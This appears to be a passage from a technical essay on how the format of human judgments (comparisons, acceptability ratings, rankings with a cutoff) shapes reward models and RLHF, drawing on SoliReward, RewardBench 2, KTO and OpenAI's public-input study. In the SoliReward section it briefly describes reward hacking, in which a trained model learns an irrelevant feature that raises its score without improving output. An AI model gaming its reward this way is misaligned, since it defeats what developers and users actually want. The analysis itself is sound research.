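In the Bradley–Terry model, exp(gap) is the ratio of votes for the two answers, so training raises this ratio to the power 1/β. If β were 1, a model that started out even would end up matching the annotators' split. At 0.1, training raises the ratio to the tenth power:

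| Share of annotators who choose A | Gap between scores | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 7 |
| 62% | 0.50 | 148 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 59,000 |
| 87.7% | 1.96 | 340 million |

The last row uses the share of people who chose to save women in the self-driving car experiment. Almost everyone in that experiment chose equal treatment when it was an option. A slight preference that most annotators share can therefore nearly eliminate an answer they consider just as good.

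Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) used an even weaker penalty in *RewardBench 2*, a test of reward models. They set β to 0.05 in most of their training runs, which would turn a gap of 0.5 into a factor of 22,000. These factors describe the end point of training, but real runs usually stop well before it. The value of β also means little by itself, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

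### Labels for single answers

A developer can avoid forced choices by training on a separate label for each answer. A well-known early method is *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which needs only "desirable" or "undesirable" for each answer. It adjusts the language model directly, without a reward model, using these formulas:

m = log(new probability / starting probability) − K

penalty for a desirable answer = w × (1 − sigmoid(β × m))

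penalty for an undesirable answer = v × (1 − sigmoid(−β × m))

K is the average of the same logarithm over the model's own answers, so m is positive if training has raised this answer's probability more than is typical. The weights w and v let a developer give one kind of label more influence.

Suppose both weights are 1 and a share p of people call an answer desirable. The average penalty is then p + (1 − 2p) × sigmoid(β × m). If p is above one half, the penalty keeps falling as the answer becomes more likely. KTO therefore pushes up both an answer that 60% of people accept and one that 90% accept, but it pushes the second four times as hard because the push is proportional to 2p − 1. Nothing in the formula keeps two desirable answers level.

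KTO produces no separate reward model, so it can't be compared with Bradley–Terry on reward model accuracy. Sun and colleagues compared a classifier with Bradley–Terry on that measure. They took ordinary pairwise comparisons, using existing reward models instead of people to pick the winners, and labeled each winner 1 and each loser 0. They then trained the classifier to predict an answer's label without seeing its opponent, and used its log-odds as the answer's score.

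The experiments covered six language models and two data sets from Anthropic. Each trained reward model picked the answer it rated highest out of 500, and an existing reward model scored that answer. The classifiers generally picked better answers than the Bradley–Terry models did, though the size of the gain varied by language model. The classifiers were also less affected by wrong labels, although the Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

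This doesn't show that acceptability ratings are better, because an excellent answer still gets a 0 if it loses to a slightly better one. The method can also widen the gap between two answers' scores. If annotators only compare "1957" with "1963", and 62% choose "1957", the classifier learns log-odds of 0.5 for "1957" and −0.5 for "1963". The gap of 1 is twice the Bradley–Terry gap, and at β = 0.1 it multiplies the odds of "1957" over "1963" by 22,000 instead of 148. These experiments could not detect the wider gap, because picking the best of 500 answers depends only on the order of the scores.

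### Keeping the passes level

In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained reward models for AI-generated video on 250,000 videos that people had labeled one at a time. Annotators marked each video pass or fail on whether its subjects were free of deformities, whether it obeyed the laws of physics and whether it matched the prompt.

Five annotators also judged a sample of videos in both formats. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.49 for pass-or-fail labels and 0.35 for comparisons, a clearer advantage for independent ratings than in the earlier studies of text. Annotators may agree more easily on whether a video has a specific flaw, such as a hand with six fingers, than on which of two flawed videos is worse.

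The researchers then turned the labels into pairs. They counted every pass as a win over every fail, even when the two videos came from different prompts, and trained on 350,000 such pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula. They added 150,000 pairs in which both videos had passed, using the half-win penalty for ties. They left out pairs in which both had failed because one failed video can be much worse than another.

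Without the pairs of passing videos, nothing limits how far apart the scores of two good videos can be. The reward model may then give its highest scores to good videos that share some irrelevant feature, and the video model learns to produce that feature instead of better videos. This is a form of reward hacking, in which training raises the score without improving what people care about.

The table shows the results when Lian and colleagues trained HunyuanVideo, a video model, with different versions of the reward model. Both quality measures come from outside tests, and higher scores are better.

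| Pairs used to train the reward model | Reward model accuracy | Human fidelity | Motion quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (video model before training) | – | 0.843 | −0.10 |
| Pass against fail | 77.6% | 0.869 | 0.17 |
| Pass against fail, ties between passes and between fails | 77.8% | 0.870 | 0.07 |
| Pass against fail, ties between passes only | 78.3% | 0.900 | 0.33 |

Leveling the passes improved the reward model's accuracy by only 0.6 points over ordinary Bradley–Terry training but doubled the gain in human fidelity. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed most of the benefit. The third row suggests the benefit didn't come merely from having more pairs, since that version had the most pairs.

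About four-fifths of the improvement in human fidelity came from one of its three parts, human identity, which rose from 0.786 to 0.860. With a simpler reward model, leveling raised fidelity by 0.02 instead of 0.03, and the gain was spread more evenly across the three parts. Lian and colleagues give no margins of error, so the fact that fidelity rose with both reward models is useful support.

These tests measured the quality of the videos, not their variety. A model that always made the same excellent video for a given prompt could still score well. The results are therefore evidence that leveling makes a reward model harder to exploit, but they don't show that it preserves several good answers.

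Lian and colleagues also tried the penalty of an ordinary pass-or-fail classifier. Used alone, it reached 76.0% accuracy, compared with 78.5% for their method in the same test. Adding it to their method barely changed accuracy but reduced human fidelity from 0.900 to 0.883. The classifier therefore did worse than a method built on Bradley–Terry, whereas classifiers usually did better in Sun and colleagues' experiments. The results may differ because the labels came from people in one study and from simulated comparisons in the other.

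Their explanation is that the classifier shrank the average gap between passes and fails, which left the video model with a weaker signal. But the classifier must also have changed the relative sizes of the gaps. The training algorithm divides the scores in each group of videos by their standard deviation, so shrinking every gap by the same proportion would have made no difference.

### One threshold or two?

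Leveling treats all accepted answers alike, including any that some people love and others dislike. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, try to keep track of such disagreement. Their reward model gives each answer an average quality r and a spread s, which is larger when opinions differ more. The probability that A beats B is

Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

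where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a number into a probability much as the sigmoid does. Comparisons can't determine these quantities, because doubling every average and every spread leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

To fix the values, the researchers add two labels for each answer, which record whether it is above a low threshold and whether it is above a high one. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1:

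| Answer | Above the low threshold | Above the high threshold | Average | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 16% | 0 | 1 |
| B | 69% | 31% | 0 | 2 |

A and B would each win half of their comparisons, but B has more admirers and more critics than A. One acceptability rating per person wouldn't be enough to detect this difference. A developer who knew only that B was above the low threshold for 69% of people couldn't rule out that B had an average of −0.5 and a spread of 1, which would produce the same percentage.

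The threshold labels in these experiments came from models rather than people. An existing reward model or one of two DeepSeek language models scored the answers, and the researchers set the thresholds at fixed percentiles of those scores. A fixed share of answers therefore fell below the low threshold, even if all of them were good.

The accuracy gains were sometimes large. On RewardBench, the predecessor of *RewardBench 2*, a small reward model trained on the MultiPref data set scored 71.7% with Bradley–Terry and between 78.4% and 82.1% with threshold labels, depending on the labels' source. When trained on the HelpSteer3 data set, it scored 79.4% with Bradley–Terry and between 79.9% and 83.8% with threshold labels.

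On a test of agreement with human votes, the gains for HelpSteer3 were only 0.5 to 2.1 points. For MultiPref, one version with threshold labels scored 58.2%, below Bradley–Terry's 59.3%.

It isn't clear how much of the gain came from having two thresholds, because the labels drew on judgments from much stronger models and the Bradley–Terry models were trained without those judgments. A fairer comparison would use the same labels to train a reward model that gives each answer only one score.

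A developer who estimates the spread also has to decide how to use it. When Fang and colleagues used their reward model to pick the best of several answers, ranking them by a low percentile of estimated quality worked better than ranking them by the average. At the 20th percentile, A would score −0.84 and B −1.68. If a developer trained a language model on these scores with β at 0.1, the odds in favor of A would grow by a factor of about 4,500. That might suit a developer who wants to avoid upsetting anyone, but the model would almost never give B, which 31% of people consider excellent.

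### Seven colors of the rainbow

Malik and colleagues built a direct test of whether reward models recognize several correct answers. The test, called Ties, makes up 102 of the 1,865 prompts in *RewardBench 2*. One prompt, "Name a color of the rainbow", has seven correct answers and many wrong ones.

The Ties score combines two requirements. Every correct answer should score higher than every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers should be bigger than the gap between the highest and lowest correct ones. Suppose "red" and "violet" are correct and "brown" is wrong, and the reward model gives "red" 5 and "brown" 2. If "violet" scores 4.5, the model meets both requirements, because "violet" is 2.5 above "brown" and only 0.5 below "red". If "violet" scores 3, the order is still right, but the model fails the second requirement, because "violet" is 1 above "brown" and 2 below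 "red".

Among the leading models in the paper, a language model judge called LMUnit had the best Ties score, 90.6%. The model with the best overall benchmark result scored 81.2% on Ties, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used as a judge, scored 67.2%. Malik and colleagues note that language model judges tend to give several answers the same rating, which makes it hard to find a single best answer but may help on Ties.

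They also trained their own Bradley–Terry reward models on pairs with one winner. The best model for each combination of starting model and training data scored between 49% and 88% on Ties. A reward model trained from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 62% with one data set, 56% with another and 88% with both. With the same combined data, one trained from Tulu 3 8B SFT scored only 61%. So a reward model can learn from comparisons alone that obviously equivalent answers are about equally good, but whether it does depends heavily on the starting model and the data.

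The effect of further training on the Ties score depended on the learning rate. Between the first and third passes through the data, the score fell from 40% to 31% at a high learning rate but rose from 46% to 50% at a low one. A reward model that fits its comparisons too closely may be learning chance preferences between equally good answers, although at the high learning rate scores on most other parts of the benchmark fell too.

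Later work offers little evidence of how much models have improved on Ties. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out the Ties prompts because they don't fit its evaluation, and *VERA* (2026) has judges select answers instead of scoring them, so its Ties results aren't comparable with the published ones. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) lists Ties as one of the benchmark's six categories, yet describes every item as having a single preferred answer. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* page covers 188 models and lists the benchmark as not yet saturated, but that label applies to the benchmark as a whole.

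Even a perfect Ties score would not guarantee that a language model keeps using all the correct answers. Suppose a reward model scores the seven correct colors at even intervals from 5 down to 4.5, and gives every wrong color a 2. It easily meets both requirements. But if the language model starts out naming all seven colors equally often, training with β at 0.1 would lead it to say "red", the highest-scoring color, 57% of the time and the lowest-scoring one 0.4% of the time. The Ties score compares the gaps between rewards with one another, while the effect of training depends on the size of those gaps relative to β.

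The prompts are also easier than many that developers care about, because their acceptable answers are undisputed, such as green for a color of the rainbow. In the Malaysian study, people disagreed about which answers were acceptable.

### Why better labels are not enough

Replacing forced choices with acceptability ratings does not necessarily solve the problem, because a reward model trained on perfect ratings can produce the same gap. In the earlier example, 88% of people accept "1957" and 82% accept "1963". The log-odds of these shares are 2 and 1.5, so a standard classifier would learn a gap of 0.5, and training would again multiply the odds by 148.

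The developer's choice of reward therefore matters as much as what annotators record. The table compares four possible rewards with β set to 0.1. In this example, 18% of people accept the wrong answer.

| Reward | Odds of "1957" over "1963" multiplied by | Odds of "1963" over the wrong answer multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of acceptance | 148 | 11 trillion |
| Log of the acceptance rate | 2.1 | 3.3 million |
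| Acceptance rate | 1.9 | 570 |
| 1 if most people accept it, otherwise 0 | 1 | 22,000 |

The second row shows the approach of Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, who reward the log-probability that an answer is good. It makes the two accepted answers nearly equally likely and still makes the wrong one very rare. The last row makes the accepted answers exactly equally likely, but an answer with 51% acceptance would gain a 22,000-fold advantage over one with 49% because they fall on opposite sides of the cutoff.

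Even if a reward model gives two answers exactly the same score, training only preserves the original model's odds of giving one rather than the other. If the original model gives "1957" 95% of the time and "1963" 5% of the time, the best possible outcome of training keeps that 19-to-1 ratio. Making "1963" more common would require a separate reward for variety or an original model that gave it more often.

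Without a penalty, training can favor one answer even when the scores are equal. Suppose a model answers "1957" 60% of the time, "1963" 20% of the time and something wrong 20% of the time. Both accepted answers get a reward of 1, and the wrong answer gets 0. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, each step strengthens an answer in proportion to how often the model gives it, times how far its reward is above average. The average reward is 0.8, so "1957" is strengthened by 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.12, and "1963" by 0.04. One such step raises the odds of "1957" over "1963" from 3 to 1 to about 3.25 to 1. The gap keeps growing until the model stops giving wrong answers, because every reward then equals the average.

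Algorithms that rescale scores within a group, like the one Lian and colleagues used, can also undo the leveling. Suppose every video in a group passes, with half scoring 4.6 and half 4.4. Dividing each score's distance from the average by the standard deviation gives +1 and −1, the same as if the scores had been 9 and 0. If the group also contains failed videos, the standard deviation is much larger and the passes get similar values. The small differences left after leveling therefore matter most when the model is already doing well.

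A system that generates many answers and shows the user the highest-scoring one has no penalty. If "1957" scores 2.00 and "1963" scores 1.99, the system will choose "1957" whenever it generates both. To show both answers over time, it would have to choose at random among answers whose scores are within some margin of the highest.

### When leveling loses too much

Sometimes people want the best of several acceptable answers. Suppose everyone accepts both "1957" and an answer that gives both dates with an explanation, but everyone prefers the second. If the starting model gives each half the time, leveling would leave half of its users with the answer they like less. A gap of 0.5 with β at 0.1 would correct this by multiplying the odds of the better answer by 148, the same factor that wrongly removed an equally good answer in the earlier example. The model would then give the better answer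 more than 99% of the time.

Lian and colleagues suggest that before leveling scores, one should ask whether two answers that share a "pass" have the same quality, apart from negligible differences. If one could still be clearly better, they advise against treating the pair as a tie. So leveling suits "Name a color of the rainbow" much better than a request for an essay, where a passing answer may be anything from adequate to outstanding.

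Leveling also removes any reward for improving once all of a model's essays pass, because outstanding essays score the same as adequate ones. A developer could raise the threshold, but then adequate essays would count as failures, even for people who would be content with them.

Partial leveling is a compromise that pulls the scores of accepted answers together without forcing them to be equal, as the half-win penalty used by Lian and colleagues does. If the penalty reduced a gap from 0.5 to 0.05, training with β at 0.1 would multiply the odds of the better answer over the other by 1.6 instead of 148. The better answer would become somewhat more common, but the model would still give the other. How much of the gap to keep depends on whether people broadly agree on which accepted answer is better. If half prefer A and half prefer B, any gap favors one group over the other.

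## Can one task collect both acceptability and preference?

An annotator can report both by ranking the answers and then drawing a line below the last one she accepts. Suppose she ranks the three answers about Malaysia's independence C, A, B, and would be content with C or A but not B. Her record is

C > A | B

Annotators who rank three answers and mark where the acceptable ones end can give 24 different responses, compared with 6 if they only rank the answers or 8 if they only mark which are acceptable. The number rises to 44 if they may also rank answers as equal.

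The combined format separates all three annotators in the earlier example about thresholds, which neither rankings nor acceptable sets could do alone. Mei's record is C > A > B |, Divya's is C | A > B, and Farah's is B > A > C |.

### Ballots and shopping surveys

The idea of collecting both rankings and approval comes from voting theory. Electowiki's *Preference approval* traces it back to at least a 1983 book by Steven Brams and Peter Fishburn. In *Voting Systems That Combine Approval and Preference*, Brams and Sanver (2006) argue that rankings and approval are different kinds of information and that neither can be derived from the other. They propose two voting systems that use both. In preference approval voting, voters rank all the candidates and mark the ones they approve of. In fallback voting, voters rank only the candidates they approve of.

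Kamwa's *On Two Voting systems that combine approval and preferences* shows that both systems are Pareto optimal, meaning they never elect a candidate if every voter prefers the same rival. Approval voting is not Pareto optimal. If everyone accepts two answers but prefers the same one, approval alone produces a tie, and the rankings break it.

Fallback voting would also save annotators some work, since they wouldn't have to rank the answers they reject. Someone who accepts two of four answers would still provide five of the six possible pairs for training a reward model. One pair would come from her ranking of the two accepted answers, and in the other four an accepted answer would beat a rejected one. But someone who accepts none of the answers would provide no pairs.

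Market researchers developed a similar format for a different reason. When a shopper answers "none" in a survey, the researcher doesn't learn which product that shopper liked best. Brazell, Diener and colleagues (2006), in *The no-choice option and dual response choice designs*, discuss a solution called dual response, in which people first make a forced choice and then answer a second question where they can reject every option.

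A developer could ask an annotator which of two model answers is better, then whether that one is good enough. An annotator who says no has rejected both answers, but the developer still knows which one she prefers. A "both are bad" button would have lost that preference. If she says yes, the developer doesn't know whether she would also accept the other answer. A follow-up question with three options (both are acceptable, only the better one is, or neither is) would also capture that.

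People may use different criteria for the two questions. Hung, Liu and colleagues found in *Dual Response in Conjoint Analysis* that shoppers considered their budget when deciding whether to buy a product, but not when choosing their favorite. If annotators do something similar, the earlier acceptability formula would fit poorly because it uses one score for both questions.

The manual for Sawtooth Software's survey program *Lighthouse Studio* recommends using the share of people who reject everything to compare groups or individuals, rather than as an absolute figure. The same caution applies to acceptance rates.

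### Flags and rankings in OpenAI's public-input study

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study in which about 1,000 people from 19 countries judged answers to prompts on sensitive subjects. OpenAI wanted to compare their views with its Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave. Each prompt had four answers. Three represented different opinions about how best to reply, and GPT-4o supplied the fourth.

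Participants first flagged any answers they found unacceptable and explained why. They then ranked all four answers twice, once by personal preference and once by what would be best for the world. They could rank answers as equal and gave reasons for both rankings. Combining the flags with either ranking gives a ranking with a line between acceptable and unacceptable answers.

The public data contain 18,384 assessments of 1,078 prompts, or about 17 per prompt. Participants flagged at least one answer in 4,901 assessments (27%). Each of these could include one to four flags, so participants flagged between 7% and 27% of all the answers they saw.

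One prompt asked whether people should stop eating beef. Answer A listed considerations on both sides, B emphasized personal freedom, C defended beef as part of many cultures, and D said people should definitely stop because cows are sentient. Of the fourteen participants who judged these answers, seven put A first in their personal rankings, five put B first, one put C first, and one tied A and B for first.

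If OpenAI had asked only for the best answer, the group would have looked divided between A and B. But only one participant flagged either answer, and that person flagged all four. Of the twelve participants who put D last or tied for last, eight flagged it and four didn't, a disagreement that the rankings don't show.

### Is "not unacceptable" the same as "acceptable"?

Participants were not necessarily content with the answers they left unflagged. The instructions reserved flags for safety violations and egregiously poor quality, and anyone who flagged an answer had to write an explanation. One participant flagged nothing on the beef prompt but called D "largely inappropriate and preachy". Another wrote that no answers were unacceptable, then described C and D as incorrect when explaining a ranking. Other participants flagged D only for telling people what to do, which suggests they applied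 a stricter standard than the instructions called for.

If we count every unflagged answer as acceptable, participants accepted all four answers in 73% of assessments. In the Malaysian study, where participants had to mark every answer as acceptable or not, they accepted all three in 26% of cases. The two studies used different prompts and answers, so the question format may not explain the whole gap. Still, a developer who wants to know how many answers people accept should ask about acceptance directly.

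OpenAI's published analyses don't describe any use of the flags. In the 2025 study, a reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The researchers then used the largest disagreements and participants' reasons to propose changes to the Spec. But participants could agree with a ranking and still object to the answer it put first. A researcher could investigate this by counting how often participants flagged that answer in the public data.

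*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) used another part of the same data. After ranking the answers, participants had rated criteria for a good reply from −10 to 10 and could add their own. For a prompt about universal basic income, one criterion was to present arguments for and against it. The researchers used these criteria to score new answers to 140 of the prompts, then asked 982 people to rank those answers. Individuals ranked the higher-scoring answer above the other in slightly more than 60% of comparisons, and the group's average ranking did so for about 75% of pairs.

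The criteria help explain why people prefer an answer, which neither a flag nor a ranking can do. But because Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores against rankings, the results don't show how many criteria an answer must meet before people accept it. Some criteria also conflict. For a prompt about polygyny in Senegal, an answer meets one criterion by leaving out religious commentary unless the user wants it, and another by including relevant Islamic context. An answer can therefore fall short of a perfect score and still be acceptable to everyone.

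### Scores that never reached the results

Cohere's *Command A* (2025), a report on the language model of the same name, describes an evaluation that also collected both kinds of judgment. Annotators scored two answers to each prompt from 1 (flawed) to 5 (perfect). They could then label common types of failure, and finally chose the better answer or marked a tie. A full evaluation used about 800 prompts and an average of 65 annotators.

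Cohere reports the results only as win rates. Command A won 50.4% of its comparisons with GPT-4o on general prompts, counting each tie as half a win. The report doesn't give the individual scores, which would help to show whether both models were excellent or both were flawed. Scoring the answers separately may still have made annotators read each one more carefully before comparing them, though Cohere didn't test this.

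The safety results in the same report show how much an absolute measure can add. AI judges rated 80.0% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers as safe, compared with 70.4% of Command A's, but Claude won only 26.4% of direct comparisons with Command A on the same prompts. Much of this difference comes from the rules of the comparison. When two answers were equally safe, the judges picked the better one, and Claude often gave a vague refusal. A developer who used only the comparisons to find the model with fewer unsafe answers would have wrongly chosen Command A.

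### Ratings and comparisons for the same answers

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) tested what each kind of judgment contributes to a reward model. Annotators rated two answers to each prompt on five qualities, including helpfulness on a five-point scale. They then said which answer was better and by how much. The researchers didn't offer a tie because they wanted annotators to look for small differences, but annotators could mark both answers as invalid.

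The difference in helpfulness ratings between two answers had a correlation of 0.90 with the strength of the preference. Comparisons still added information when the helpfulness ratings were equal, because annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of those pairs.

Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that comparisons capture finer differences in quality. But annotators had instructions to choose the shorter answer if the two were otherwise tied. Annotators who followed this rule would agree with each other even if they saw no difference in quality, so some of the 45.5% may come from the rule.

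The researchers then trained reward models on different combinations of the data and measured their accuracy on RewardBench:

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ratings only | 93.0% |
| Comparisons only | 92.7% |
| Comparisons, then ratings | 92.2% |
| Ratings, then the same ratings turned into pairs | 92.9% |
| Ratings, then comparisons | 93.7% |

Ratings and comparisons worked about equally well on their own, and using both worked best. The fourth row is a control because it has two stages of training but no new judgments. It suggests that the improvement in the last row came from the comparisons, not just from more training.

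The improvement is small, however. The researchers selected the best saved version of each model by its score on this same benchmark, which makes differences of less than one point hard to trust. When they removed 42 prompts that overlapped with the benchmark and retrained the model, accuracy fell from 93.7% to 93.3%.

Comparisons made a bigger difference when the researchers trained a language model on pairs without a separate reward model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses an AI judge to compare a model's answers with those of another model, the trained model scored 40.4% after training on comparisons and 32.6% after training on ratings turned into pairs. The original model had scored 38.1%, so training on the converted ratings lowered its score.

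Combining the data in this way makes it harder to tell from a score how good an answer is. The reward model trained on ratings typically gives scores between 0 and 4, where 3 means mostly helpful. The best combined model's scores on the benchmark's answers ranged from −33.5 to about 2.7, and an answer that scored −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse one in its pair. Training on comparisons had improved the model's accuracy, but its scores no longer corresponded to fixed levels of helpfulness. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend rating-trained models for filtering data by a fixed standard, and comparison-trained models for RLHF.

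### Time, order and contradictions

Participants in OpenAI's study took a median of 22 minutes per prompt and earned $30 for each prompt they completed after the first five. These figures are a poor guide to the time and money needed to add an acceptability line to a ranking, because the task also included two rankings, written reasons and ratings of criteria.

Drawing the line between acceptable and unacceptable answers may take little extra work, since the annotator has already read them. If she has ranked nine answers, there are ten possible places for the line. A developer could ask whether the middle answer is acceptable, then repeat the question in the upper or lower half of the ranking, depending on her reply. This takes at most four yes-or-no questions instead of nine. The shortcut assumes that she accepts every answer she ranks above an acceptable one, so it can't reveal exceptions.

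Asking both questions can also change the answers to each. An annotator who has just rated A above B may choose A in the comparison to be consistent, which could have inflated the 0.90 correlation in the HelpSteer2 data. If she compares the answers first, the winner may seem more acceptable than it otherwise would. Even with the comparison first, she learns after one or two prompts that a question about acceptability is coming, and knowing this could affect her choices in the way *Rejectable Choice Sets* describes.

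To measure these effects, a developer could randomly assign some annotators to rate first, some to compare first, and some to do only one of the tasks. An 80% chance of detecting a drop in the acceptance rate from 65% to 60% would require about 1,500 ratings per group, and more if each annotator contributes many ratings. Small pilot studies would therefore detect only the largest effects.

Annotators may also contradict themselves by accepting one answer and rejecting another that they ranked higher. If someone ranked answers at random and flipped a coin to accept or reject each one, this would happen 25% of the time with two answers, 50% with three and 69% with four. A contradiction rate close to these figures would suggest careless work.

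On the beef prompt, eight participants flagged some but not all of the answers. None of the eight put a flagged answer above an unflagged one in the personal ranking. One did so in the ranking of what would be best for the world, placing answer D second despite having flagged it for telling people what to do. This may be a slip, or the participant may dislike being given orders but think the advice would do the world some good.

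Software can prevent contradictions by making annotators mark the cutoff for acceptability within their ranking, but the developer loses a way to detect careless work and can't see when people use different criteria for acceptability and preference. The developer would do better to collect the two judgments separately, point out any conflict, and let the annotator correct or explain it. The developer should keep the original judgments as well as the corrected ones.

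### Choosing a format

The combined format is most useful when the developer needs to know how preferences and acceptance go together in the same person. Many purposes need less than that:

| Purpose | Suitable format | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better of two models | Comparison with a tie | Both models may be bad, so have annotators rate at least a sample of the answers separately |
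| Finding unacceptable answers | A yes-or-no question about each answer, with "cannot tell" and a space for reasons | An answer without a flag may not be acceptable |
| Measuring how many answers are acceptable | Acceptability ratings, with each person's full set on record | Thresholds differ between people, and the wording must say who the answer should be acceptable to |
| Training a reward model | Ratings and comparisons of the same answers | The gain over one format may be small, and training on comparisons can remove the meaning of the scores |
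| Mapping disagreement between groups | A ranking with a line, plus reasons | People in every group must judge the same answers, and each group must be large enough to compare |
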